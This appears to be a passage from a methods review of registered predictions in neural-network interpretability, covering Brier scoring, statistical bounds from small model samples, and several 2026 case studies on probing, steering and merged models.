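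*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) is the closest precedent for cross-model predictions, though it predicts performance rather than internal structure. Its formulas, published in May, predict how future language models will perform on certain tasks from their scores on standard benchmarks. The paper reports that when the formulas were checked in September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, their predictions were accurate, while simpler forecasts based on training compute did much worse.

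### Scoring the forecasts

A pass mark turns each model into a yes or a no. The Brier score also takes account of how confident the forecaster was:

Brier score = mean of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the model has an induction head by the registered criterion and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25.

Researchers get the best expected score by forecasting the probability they believe. If a researcher believes that a structure has an 80% chance of being present, forecasting 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Forecasting 1 would raise the expected score to 0.2, which is worse. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. They require a probability for each prediction. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), for example, recorded probabilities for 14 predictions.

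For the 12 transformers, three possible results would give these scores:

| Result | Claim | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| The nine deeper models have induction heads, and the three one-layer models do not | 0.0025 | 0.2275 |
| The same, except that one two-layer model has none | 0.0775 | 0.3025 |
| All 12 models have induction heads | 0.2275 | 0.0025 |

In the first row, the claim's forecasts are off by 0.05 for every model, so its score is 0.05² = 0.0025. The rival's forecasts are off by 0.05 for nine models and by 0.95 for the other three, so its score is (9 × 0.0025 + 3 × 0.9025)/12 = 0.2275. In the second row, the claim still passes under the registered rule, but one confident wrong forecast makes its score 31 times worse.

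The claim and its rival score differently only on the three one-layer models. If the groups had trained only deeper models and all had induction heads, both forecasters would have scored 0.0025, and the test would have given no reason to prefer the two-head account. If one of the one-layer models could not be scored, the comparison would lose a third of its evidence.

A forecast of 0.95 everywhere is also an easy rival to beat. Someone who guessed that about a quarter of the models would lack induction heads, and so forecast 0.75 everywhere, would score 0.1875 in the first row. A forecaster who thought only size matters might expect the heads to be missing from the smallest model in each family, the one with two layers. That forecast would be wrong about six of the 12 models and score 0.4525. Registering several rival forecasts makes it clearer what a good score rules out.

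### What a clean sweep proves

Suppose all 12 forecasts turn out right. If the claim fails in a fraction q of the target population, the chance of seeing no failures in 12 independent models is (1 − q)¹². Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 22%

A perfect record on 12 models is therefore compatible with a claim that fails in one model out of five. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to 5% would take 59 independent models without a failure.

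Models from one family are not independent, because they share a training recipe. For families of m models whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, a standard approximation for the effective number of models is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 12 models in families of four and a correlation of 0.6, this gives 12/(1 + 3 × 0.6), or about 4.3. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 22% to about 50%. Spreading the same 12 models over more families gives a much tighter bound:

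| Design, with a correlation of 0.6 within families | Effective number of models | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 families, one model each | 12 | 22% |
| 6 families of two | 7.5 | 33% |
| 3 families of four | 4.3 | 50% |
| 1 family of 12 | 1.6 | 85% |

These bounds are approximate because the formula comes from the precision of an average. The correlation has to come from earlier studies, because when every prediction succeeds, the results have no variation from which to estimate it. Thomas and colleagues' results give some indication of how much relatedness can matter. Overall, about 27% of false results carried over from one model to the next. Within a single company's models, the figure was as high as 50% in some cases, though these subsets were small.

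The bound also counts all 12 forecasts equally, but only the forecasts for the three one-layer models, one per family, distinguish the claim from its rival. With no failures in three independent models, the upper bound is 63%. If the researcher can test more models, these should be one-layer models from new families.

### The Predictive Understanding Benchmark

*Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* proposes a standing competition based on such scores, the Predictive Understanding Benchmark (PUB). Any interpretability method could enter and would be judged by proper scoring rules. There would be four regimes of increasing difficulty, with transfer to other models as the "acid test". The position paper argues that demanding a mechanistic account of AI is a double standard, since doctors prescribe lithium and give anaesthetics without fully knowing how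 they work.

A pilot compared a linear probe with behavioural features on Gemma-2-2B-IT, using TruthfulQA and SimpleQA. On data unlike its training data, the probe had a Brier score of 0.501, compared with 0.104 for the behavioural features (lower is better). The ranking of methods changed between regimes, so a benchmark with only one regime could have ranked a different method first.

The paper describes the probe's score of 0.501 as chance, so the pilot probably used Brier's original formula, which adds the squared errors for both possible outcomes. This doubles every score, so always forecasting 0.5 scores 0.5. Under the formula above, the same forecast scores 0.25, and 0.501 would be far worse than chance. A registration should therefore include the formula as well as the name of the score.

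The paper also reports a behavioural finding from four model families (Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral). Limiting the number of tokens a model could use for step-by-step reasoning made it worse at problems that combine several steps, but not at matching patterns. The probe comparison used only the one Gemma model, so it did not test a prediction on an uninspected model.

A method can do well on PUB without identifying any structure, because predictions based on behavioural features are scored by the same rules. That suits someone who only needs to know what a model will do. A test of a claim about induction heads must forecast the result of a measurement inside the model.

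If the acid test were added, the organisers would also have to decide how much of the second model a contestant may examine before submitting a forecast, since transferring a probe to that model normally requires its activations.

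## Registered predictions and how they fared

In 2026, several researchers committed to numerical predictions about neural networks before measuring, and published both the hits and the misses. Most predictions were about a network's behavior, or about new inputs to a network the researchers had already studied. Only a few were about the internals of a network nobody had examined.

### A pronoun rule that models learn and then lose

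A language model should give "she" a higher probability than "he" after "Sue cried because". In *Natural Ungrokking*, Juliana Li and Diya Sreedhar tested whether small transformers with 11.5 million parameters followed this rule throughout training. One model trained on web text chose correctly in 94% of test sentences by step 925, but in almost none by step 3,500. By then it preferred "he", the more common pronoun in the corpus, whatever the name. It still chose "he" after "Tom cried because", so it had not lost the construction itself.

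Li and Sreedhar claim that what happens to a rule depends on how often the training text supports it. For the pronoun rule, they counted each "she" within 16 tokens of a feminine cue such as a girl's name. TinyStories, a corpus of simple stories, had about one such case per 600 tokens. The web corpus had too few for their method to measure.

An earlier prediction, based only on the amount of training data per parameter, had failed. Li and Sreedhar then trained 18 networks, with three seeds for each combination of two corpora and three amounts of data. They fixed four predictions in advance, and all four passed:

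- The pronoun rule survives in every TinyStories run but not in runs on the full web corpus. It survived in all nine TinyStories runs and in none of the nine web runs.
- Four rules with more support, such as using "an" before a vowel, stay above 80% accuracy on the full web corpus.
- The rule for reflexive pronouns ("herself") ends below 80% on web text.
- The pronoun rule does no better on the full web corpus than on the smallest portion of it.

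These results alone can't show that frequency is the cause, because the two corpora differ in many other ways. Li and Sreedhar therefore edited TinyStories, replacing "she" with "he" after girls' names. When they replaced every instance, the rule disappeared in all three seeds. They also replaced "an" with "a" before vowels, and accuracy fell steadily from 96% to 0% as they replaced more instances. They had expected this rule to survive with half the instances replaced, but accuracy had already fallen to 67% by then.

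For the reverse edit, Li and Sreedhar added sentences supporting the pronoun rule to the web text, at up to three times the density in TinyStories, and predicted that the rule would survive. No run showed a valid recovery. This is a serious problem for the simple form of the claim, which implies that frequency alone should have saved the rule. One possible reason is that the added sentences used different names from the test sentences, so the model had to generalise from one set of names to the other.

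They also tested public checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-1B, which other groups had trained on different text. They predicted that the rule would collapse further in smaller models. Across five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the rank correlation was 0.894. That value results when the two smallest models are in the right order and the three largest tie, which fits the finding that the collapse had disappeared by 410 million parameters. With three models tied at the top, a random order would match this one time in 20. But the prediction was safer than a one-in-20 guess, because anyone who expects larger models to be better at grammar would also have made it.

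More exact predictions about the public models did worse. The depth of the collapse in Pythia-70M missed its pass mark by 0.008, and a prediction about borderline cases also failed. Such a small miss is little evidence against the claim, but recording it as a miss keeps the researchers from moving the pass mark.

### Behaviour and structure in the same study

To study the mechanism, Li and Sreedhar tracked a margin, averaged over prompts with girls' names:

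margin = mean of [log p("she") − log p("he")]

They predicted that the margin would cross zero as the rule collapsed. In the two web seeds where the measure met its own conditions, it crossed zero within 100 steps of the collapse. But the margin and the accuracy score both depend on the model's output probabilities, since accuracy is scored by whether "she" is more probable than "he" in each test sentence. The two should therefore change at about the same time when computed on the same kind of prompt, whatever happens inside the network.

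Li and Sreedhar wrongly predicted that the margin would be negative at the end of every web run. In one run on a reduced amount of web text, the model still chose correctly in 77% of sentences, and the margin ended slightly above zero. That one run met the condition they had registered for refuting the prediction.

In all, they registered 42 predictions. Sorting them by what they measured gives roughly this picture:

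| What the prediction was about | Passed | Failed | Unscoreable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which rules the model follows | 17 | 10 | 1 |
| The margin between "she" and "he" | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Structure inside the network | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The only registered prediction about internal structure was about the geometry of the token embeddings, and the measure failed its own check. The study is therefore good evidence that researchers can predict some of what a network will learn, but it didn't test whether they can predict how the network represents it.

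Li and Sreedhar looked inside the networks only after they knew the other results, so they labelled these findings exploratory. Where the rule survived, one attention head in the last layer supplied 75% to 90% of the heads' total contribution to the margin at its peak, and removing that head removed almost the whole margin. Which of the layer's two heads dominated varied between seeds. Where the rule had collapsed, neither head dominated. This would make a good cross-model prediction for a new seed if the researcher predicted that one head would dominate without specifying which.

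The networks for such a test already exist, in 18 runs from three seeds that Li and Sreedhar set aside without looking at the results. They plan to use these runs to test a revised theory of where the boundary between survival and collapse lies. Their registered theory compared how often the text supports a rule with how often it supports the competing pattern, and both of its predictions failed. The counting method missed girls' names in the web text because the tokeniser had split them. A simpler count gives ratios of 0.46 and 0.50 for the two rules that collapsed, and above 1 for all the others.

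The simpler count fits well, but Li and Sreedhar found it after seeing the outcomes. The unread seeds are also a weak test of it, since they use the same two corpora. Anyone who knows the results of the first three seeds can predict the next three without any theory. A third corpus, where the count and some simpler guess predict different results, would be a harder test.

### Predicting what a model will not encode

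Another researcher registered predictions about activations directly. The researcher hypothesized that the residual stream encodes a property of the input if and only if the model needs that property to predict the next token. This is a bold claim because it implies that some properties will be absent from the residual stream.

For the first test, the researcher planned to train a six-layer transformer on paths through 100,000 mazes, each with 8 × 8 cells. The next step in a path depends on the current cell and the goal, but not on where the path started. The researcher predicted in the registration that a probe for the starting cell would be at most 0.10 more accurate on the trained network than on an untrained one. The prediction was wrong. The probe's accuracy was 0.20 on the trained network and 0.05 on the untrained one, a gap of 0.152.

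The researcher then weakened the hypothesis. In the new version, attention also copies some input tokens forward whether or not they are useful, so a property of a single token may persist. A property that the model would have to compute from several tokens should still be absent unless it is useful.

Four days after registering the maze prediction, the researcher registered two more, about a model of web-server logs that did not yet exist:

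| Property | Prediction | Gap between trained and untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the first request in a session | Present, with a gap of at least 0.10 | 0.168 |
| Running count of large responses | Absent | 0.29, or 0.22 after a control for position |

The control was necessary because the count rises through a session, so a probe could estimate the count from position alone. The researcher added it after seeing the first result, but it gave the hypothesis a second chance to be confirmed, which makes the failure more convincing.

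The remaining claim is that models carry input tokens forward. The researcher counts the maze result as a success for this claim, but that result suggested the claim in the first place, so only the first-request result supports it independently. That support is also ambiguous, because the size of the first request may indicate the kind of session and so help the model predict later requests. If it does, the original hypothesis would have predicted the same result. The running count might be useful for similar reasons. Before another test, the researcher would need a way to measure, without using the probe, how much a property helps prediction.

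These are among the few registered predictions about the internals of networks that nobody had yet trained. The networks are small, and the researcher gave the remaining claim only about a 40% chance of surviving the next serious test.

### Sign errors in five larger models

A language model that calculates a determinant or integrates by parts sometimes writes one wrong sign and does everything else correctly. For example, Qwen-2.5-72B gave 323 for a determinant of 83 because it wrote a minus instead of a plus. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* traces such errors in five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters.

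The researchers used a first batch of cases from each model to choose which layers to test, then fixed six predictions for that model about a second batch. The predictions covered how late in the network the sign is determined, which layers contribute to it, whether a single direction separates minus from plus, and what various interventions would do. In the last test, the researchers subtracted that direction from the activations and counted how often the written sign changed.

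| Model | Predictions confirmed | Signs changed by the strongest steering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 1 of 5 | 27% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5 of 6 | 58% |
| Phi-4-14B | 6 of 6 | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6 of 6 | 44% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 5 of 6 | 24% |

The researchers got 23 of 29 predictions right, which shows that they understood each model well enough to predict new cases in it. The total does not estimate how often findings transfer between models, because each model had its own predictions. For example, they correctly predicted that steering would spoil at least 40% of correct answers in Mistral, and that a different intervention would spoil at most 5% in Llama.

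The most interesting prediction was that steering would fail in Phi-4, changing at most 10% of the signs. It changed 6 of 145, about 4%. But in the first batch, removing the chosen layers' contribution had already shown almost no effect in Phi-4, so this failure was easier to predict than it may seem.

Most of the misses came from Gemma. The researchers had fixed layers 55 and 58 for the test, but the second batch showed the strongest effects at layers 58 and 60. They scored the registered layers and accepted four near-misses, although the paper's main results use layers 58 and 60.

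The scoring rules also affected which predictions counted as successes. On the calculus task, both models fell just short of the pass mark for deciding the sign late. Mistral reached 55.7% against a pass mark of 60%, and Phi-4 reached 92.2% against 95%. The researchers scored this as a near-miss for Mistral but a success for Phi-4, because Phi-4's registration had a rule for combining the two tasks.

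The paper suggests that models differ because layers that always push towards minus are easy to steer, while layers that strengthen whichever sign the model has already chosen are hard to steer. Llama doesn't fit this explanation. Steering changed 44% of its signs, even though its last important layer is the clearest example of strengthening. Phi-4 stands out in other ways, favouring its chosen sign by a much larger margin and spreading the work over about 15 layers. Researchers could measure these two properties in a sixth model and register a prediction of how well steering will work before testing it.

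### Merged models

Engineers can combine two fine-tuned versions of a language model by adding both sets of weight changes to the original. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, Chencheng Zhu studied how the two changes interact inside the merged model. The interaction at a given layer is

I = h_AB − h_A − h_B + h_0

where h_0 is the original model's activation, h_A and h_B are the activations with one change each, and h_AB is the activation with both. If the effects of the two changes simply add up, I is zero.

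Zhu began freezing predictions in August 2026 and lists 14 from the original study. Seven held, four failed, and three were split, usually because the general claim was right but a number was wrong. One of the seven that held was that the software would pass its numerical checks, which is not a claim about merging.

Nine of the predictions had both a numerical probability and a clear outcome, so they can be scored. Zhu's average forecast was 59%, and five of the nine (56%) held, so the overall confidence was about right. But the Brier score was 0.242, hardly better than the 0.25 Zhu would have got by forecasting 50% every time. The probabilities barely indicated which predictions would hold. Two predictions forecast at 70%, for example, had opposite outcomes.

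One of the misses led to a new prediction. Zhu had expected layers to generate less interaction when the prompt was wrapped in an instruction template, but they generated more. Zhu recorded this as a failure and, before the next experiment, wrote a new version of the plan, which included a prediction that removing the interaction would affect the model's output much more for plain prompts than for wrapped ones. This held, and the effect was about 13 times as large for plain prompts on average. Zhu later registered tests of whether removing the interaction would repair merges that had gone wrong, and every one failed.

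The original 14 predictions were about Qwen2.5-1.5B. Zhu also made four predictions about Llama-3.2-1B before training any fine-tuned versions of it, which is close to a cross-model prediction about internal structure. The main finding held in Llama, where removing the interaction again did more to make the two changes add up than equally large edits in other directions did. However, the removal had 14 to 337 times as much effect for one pair of tasks as for another in the small Qwen model, and only 2.6 to 5.5 times as much in Llama.

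### Forecasts for models with billions of parameters

Before running any experiment for *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) forecast a range for how accurately models would do each of 12 tasks when steered. The forecasts covered six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. To steer a model, Nadaf took its average activation on prompts with worked examples of a task, such as forming plurals, and subtracted its average activation on prompts without them. Adding this difference, called a function vector, should make the model do the task without examples.

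| Task | Forecast accuracy | Lowest and highest result in the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 0.35–0.55 | 0.82, 0.98 |
| Plural | 0.30–0.50 | 0.85, 1.00 |
| First letter of a word | 0.05–0.20 | 0.36, 0.78 |
| Reversed word | 0.00–0.08 | 0.03, 0.39 |
| Broader category of a word | 0.25–0.45 | 0.09, 0.90 |

For the first three tasks, all six models beat the forecast. This may be partly because Nadaf reported the best accuracy across all layers and eight steering strengths, which raises the result for every task. The last row shows a deeper problem, since no range with a width of 0.2 can be right for two models that differ by 0.8. A model's accuracy without examples or steering was a better guide, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87, so Nadaf could have used it to make a separate forecast for each model.

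Nadaf also expected to find tasks where the correct answer was readable in a model's middle layers but steering failed. This happened in only 3 of the 72 combinations of task and model, all in Mistral. In 10 combinations, steering worked even though the answer was not readable by the same method.

Registered forecasts can also concern similarity between models. Shi and colleagues argued that correcting CKA for chance can remove a real trend when researchers report the best of many layer pairs. From measurements on single models, they predicted a drop in the first Llama family, where the correction changed the trend in similarity with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. Their preregistered tests confirmed the main predictions of a related theory in two simplified mathematical models. Several of the theory's predictions failed in trained networks that did not meet its assumptions.

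The largest model with a registered forecast here has 129 billion parameters. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that the Marin team registered a final loss of 2.252 before training it. The actual loss was lower, so the model did better than forecast, but without a stated margin of error it is hard to say whether the forecast succeeded. A forecast of the loss also does not test any claim about the model's internals.

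### Comparing the cases

| Study | What was unseen | How risky the predictions were | Who could verify the date | What changed after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Natural Ungrokking* | New training runs and results on public checkpoints | Low for the order of model sizes, higher for the effects of editing the text | Readers of the authors' Git history | The authors proposed a new count and kept seeds unread to test it |
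| The maze and web-log study | Networks not yet trained | High, since two properties had to be absent | Anyone who saw the public repository at the time | The researcher weakened the hypothesis and tested it on new data |
| *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* | New cases in models already studied | Mixed, since some pass marks required only a positive average | Readers of the authors' Git history | The score stood, but the main results used better layers |
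| *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* | New measurements on Qwen models, and new fine-tuned versions of a Llama model | Moderate, with most forecasts between 45% and 70% | Readers of the author's released log | Zhu wrote new predictions before the next experiment |
| Nadaf | The effects of steering in six public models | High, with ranges 0.05 to 0.25 wide | Nobody beyond the author's own statement | Nadaf reported the opposite of the main hypothesis |

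Predictions about order or direction did better than predictions about size. Li and Sreedhar correctly predicted the order of the Pythia models but not how far the smallest would collapse. Zhu's main effect reappeared in Llama but was much weaker. Nadaf's predicted ranges were often far too low. A correct prediction of direction alone is usually weaker evidence than a correct prediction of size.

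As McCann argues, a fixed pass mark prevents researchers from quietly replacing a failed claim with a weaker one. The maze researcher weakened the claim openly and tested the new version on new data. *Before the Choice* (2026) gives a stricter example. A registered probe performed close to chance on 293 new pairs of cases, so the researchers closed the hypothesis as "not met" and barred themselves from using the same test data to choose new methods. They investigated in a separate study whether the model had not made the information available or the probe could not read it.

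The dates of the predictions are the weakest part of the record. For all five studies in the table, these depend on the researchers' own files or statements, even where the files are now public. Using an outside registry would have taken little effort. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of studies of the software around a language model, has an OSF registration dated 07:23 UTC on 3 November 2026 and a commit in the researchers' own repository. The researchers kept the registration private until they posted the paper.
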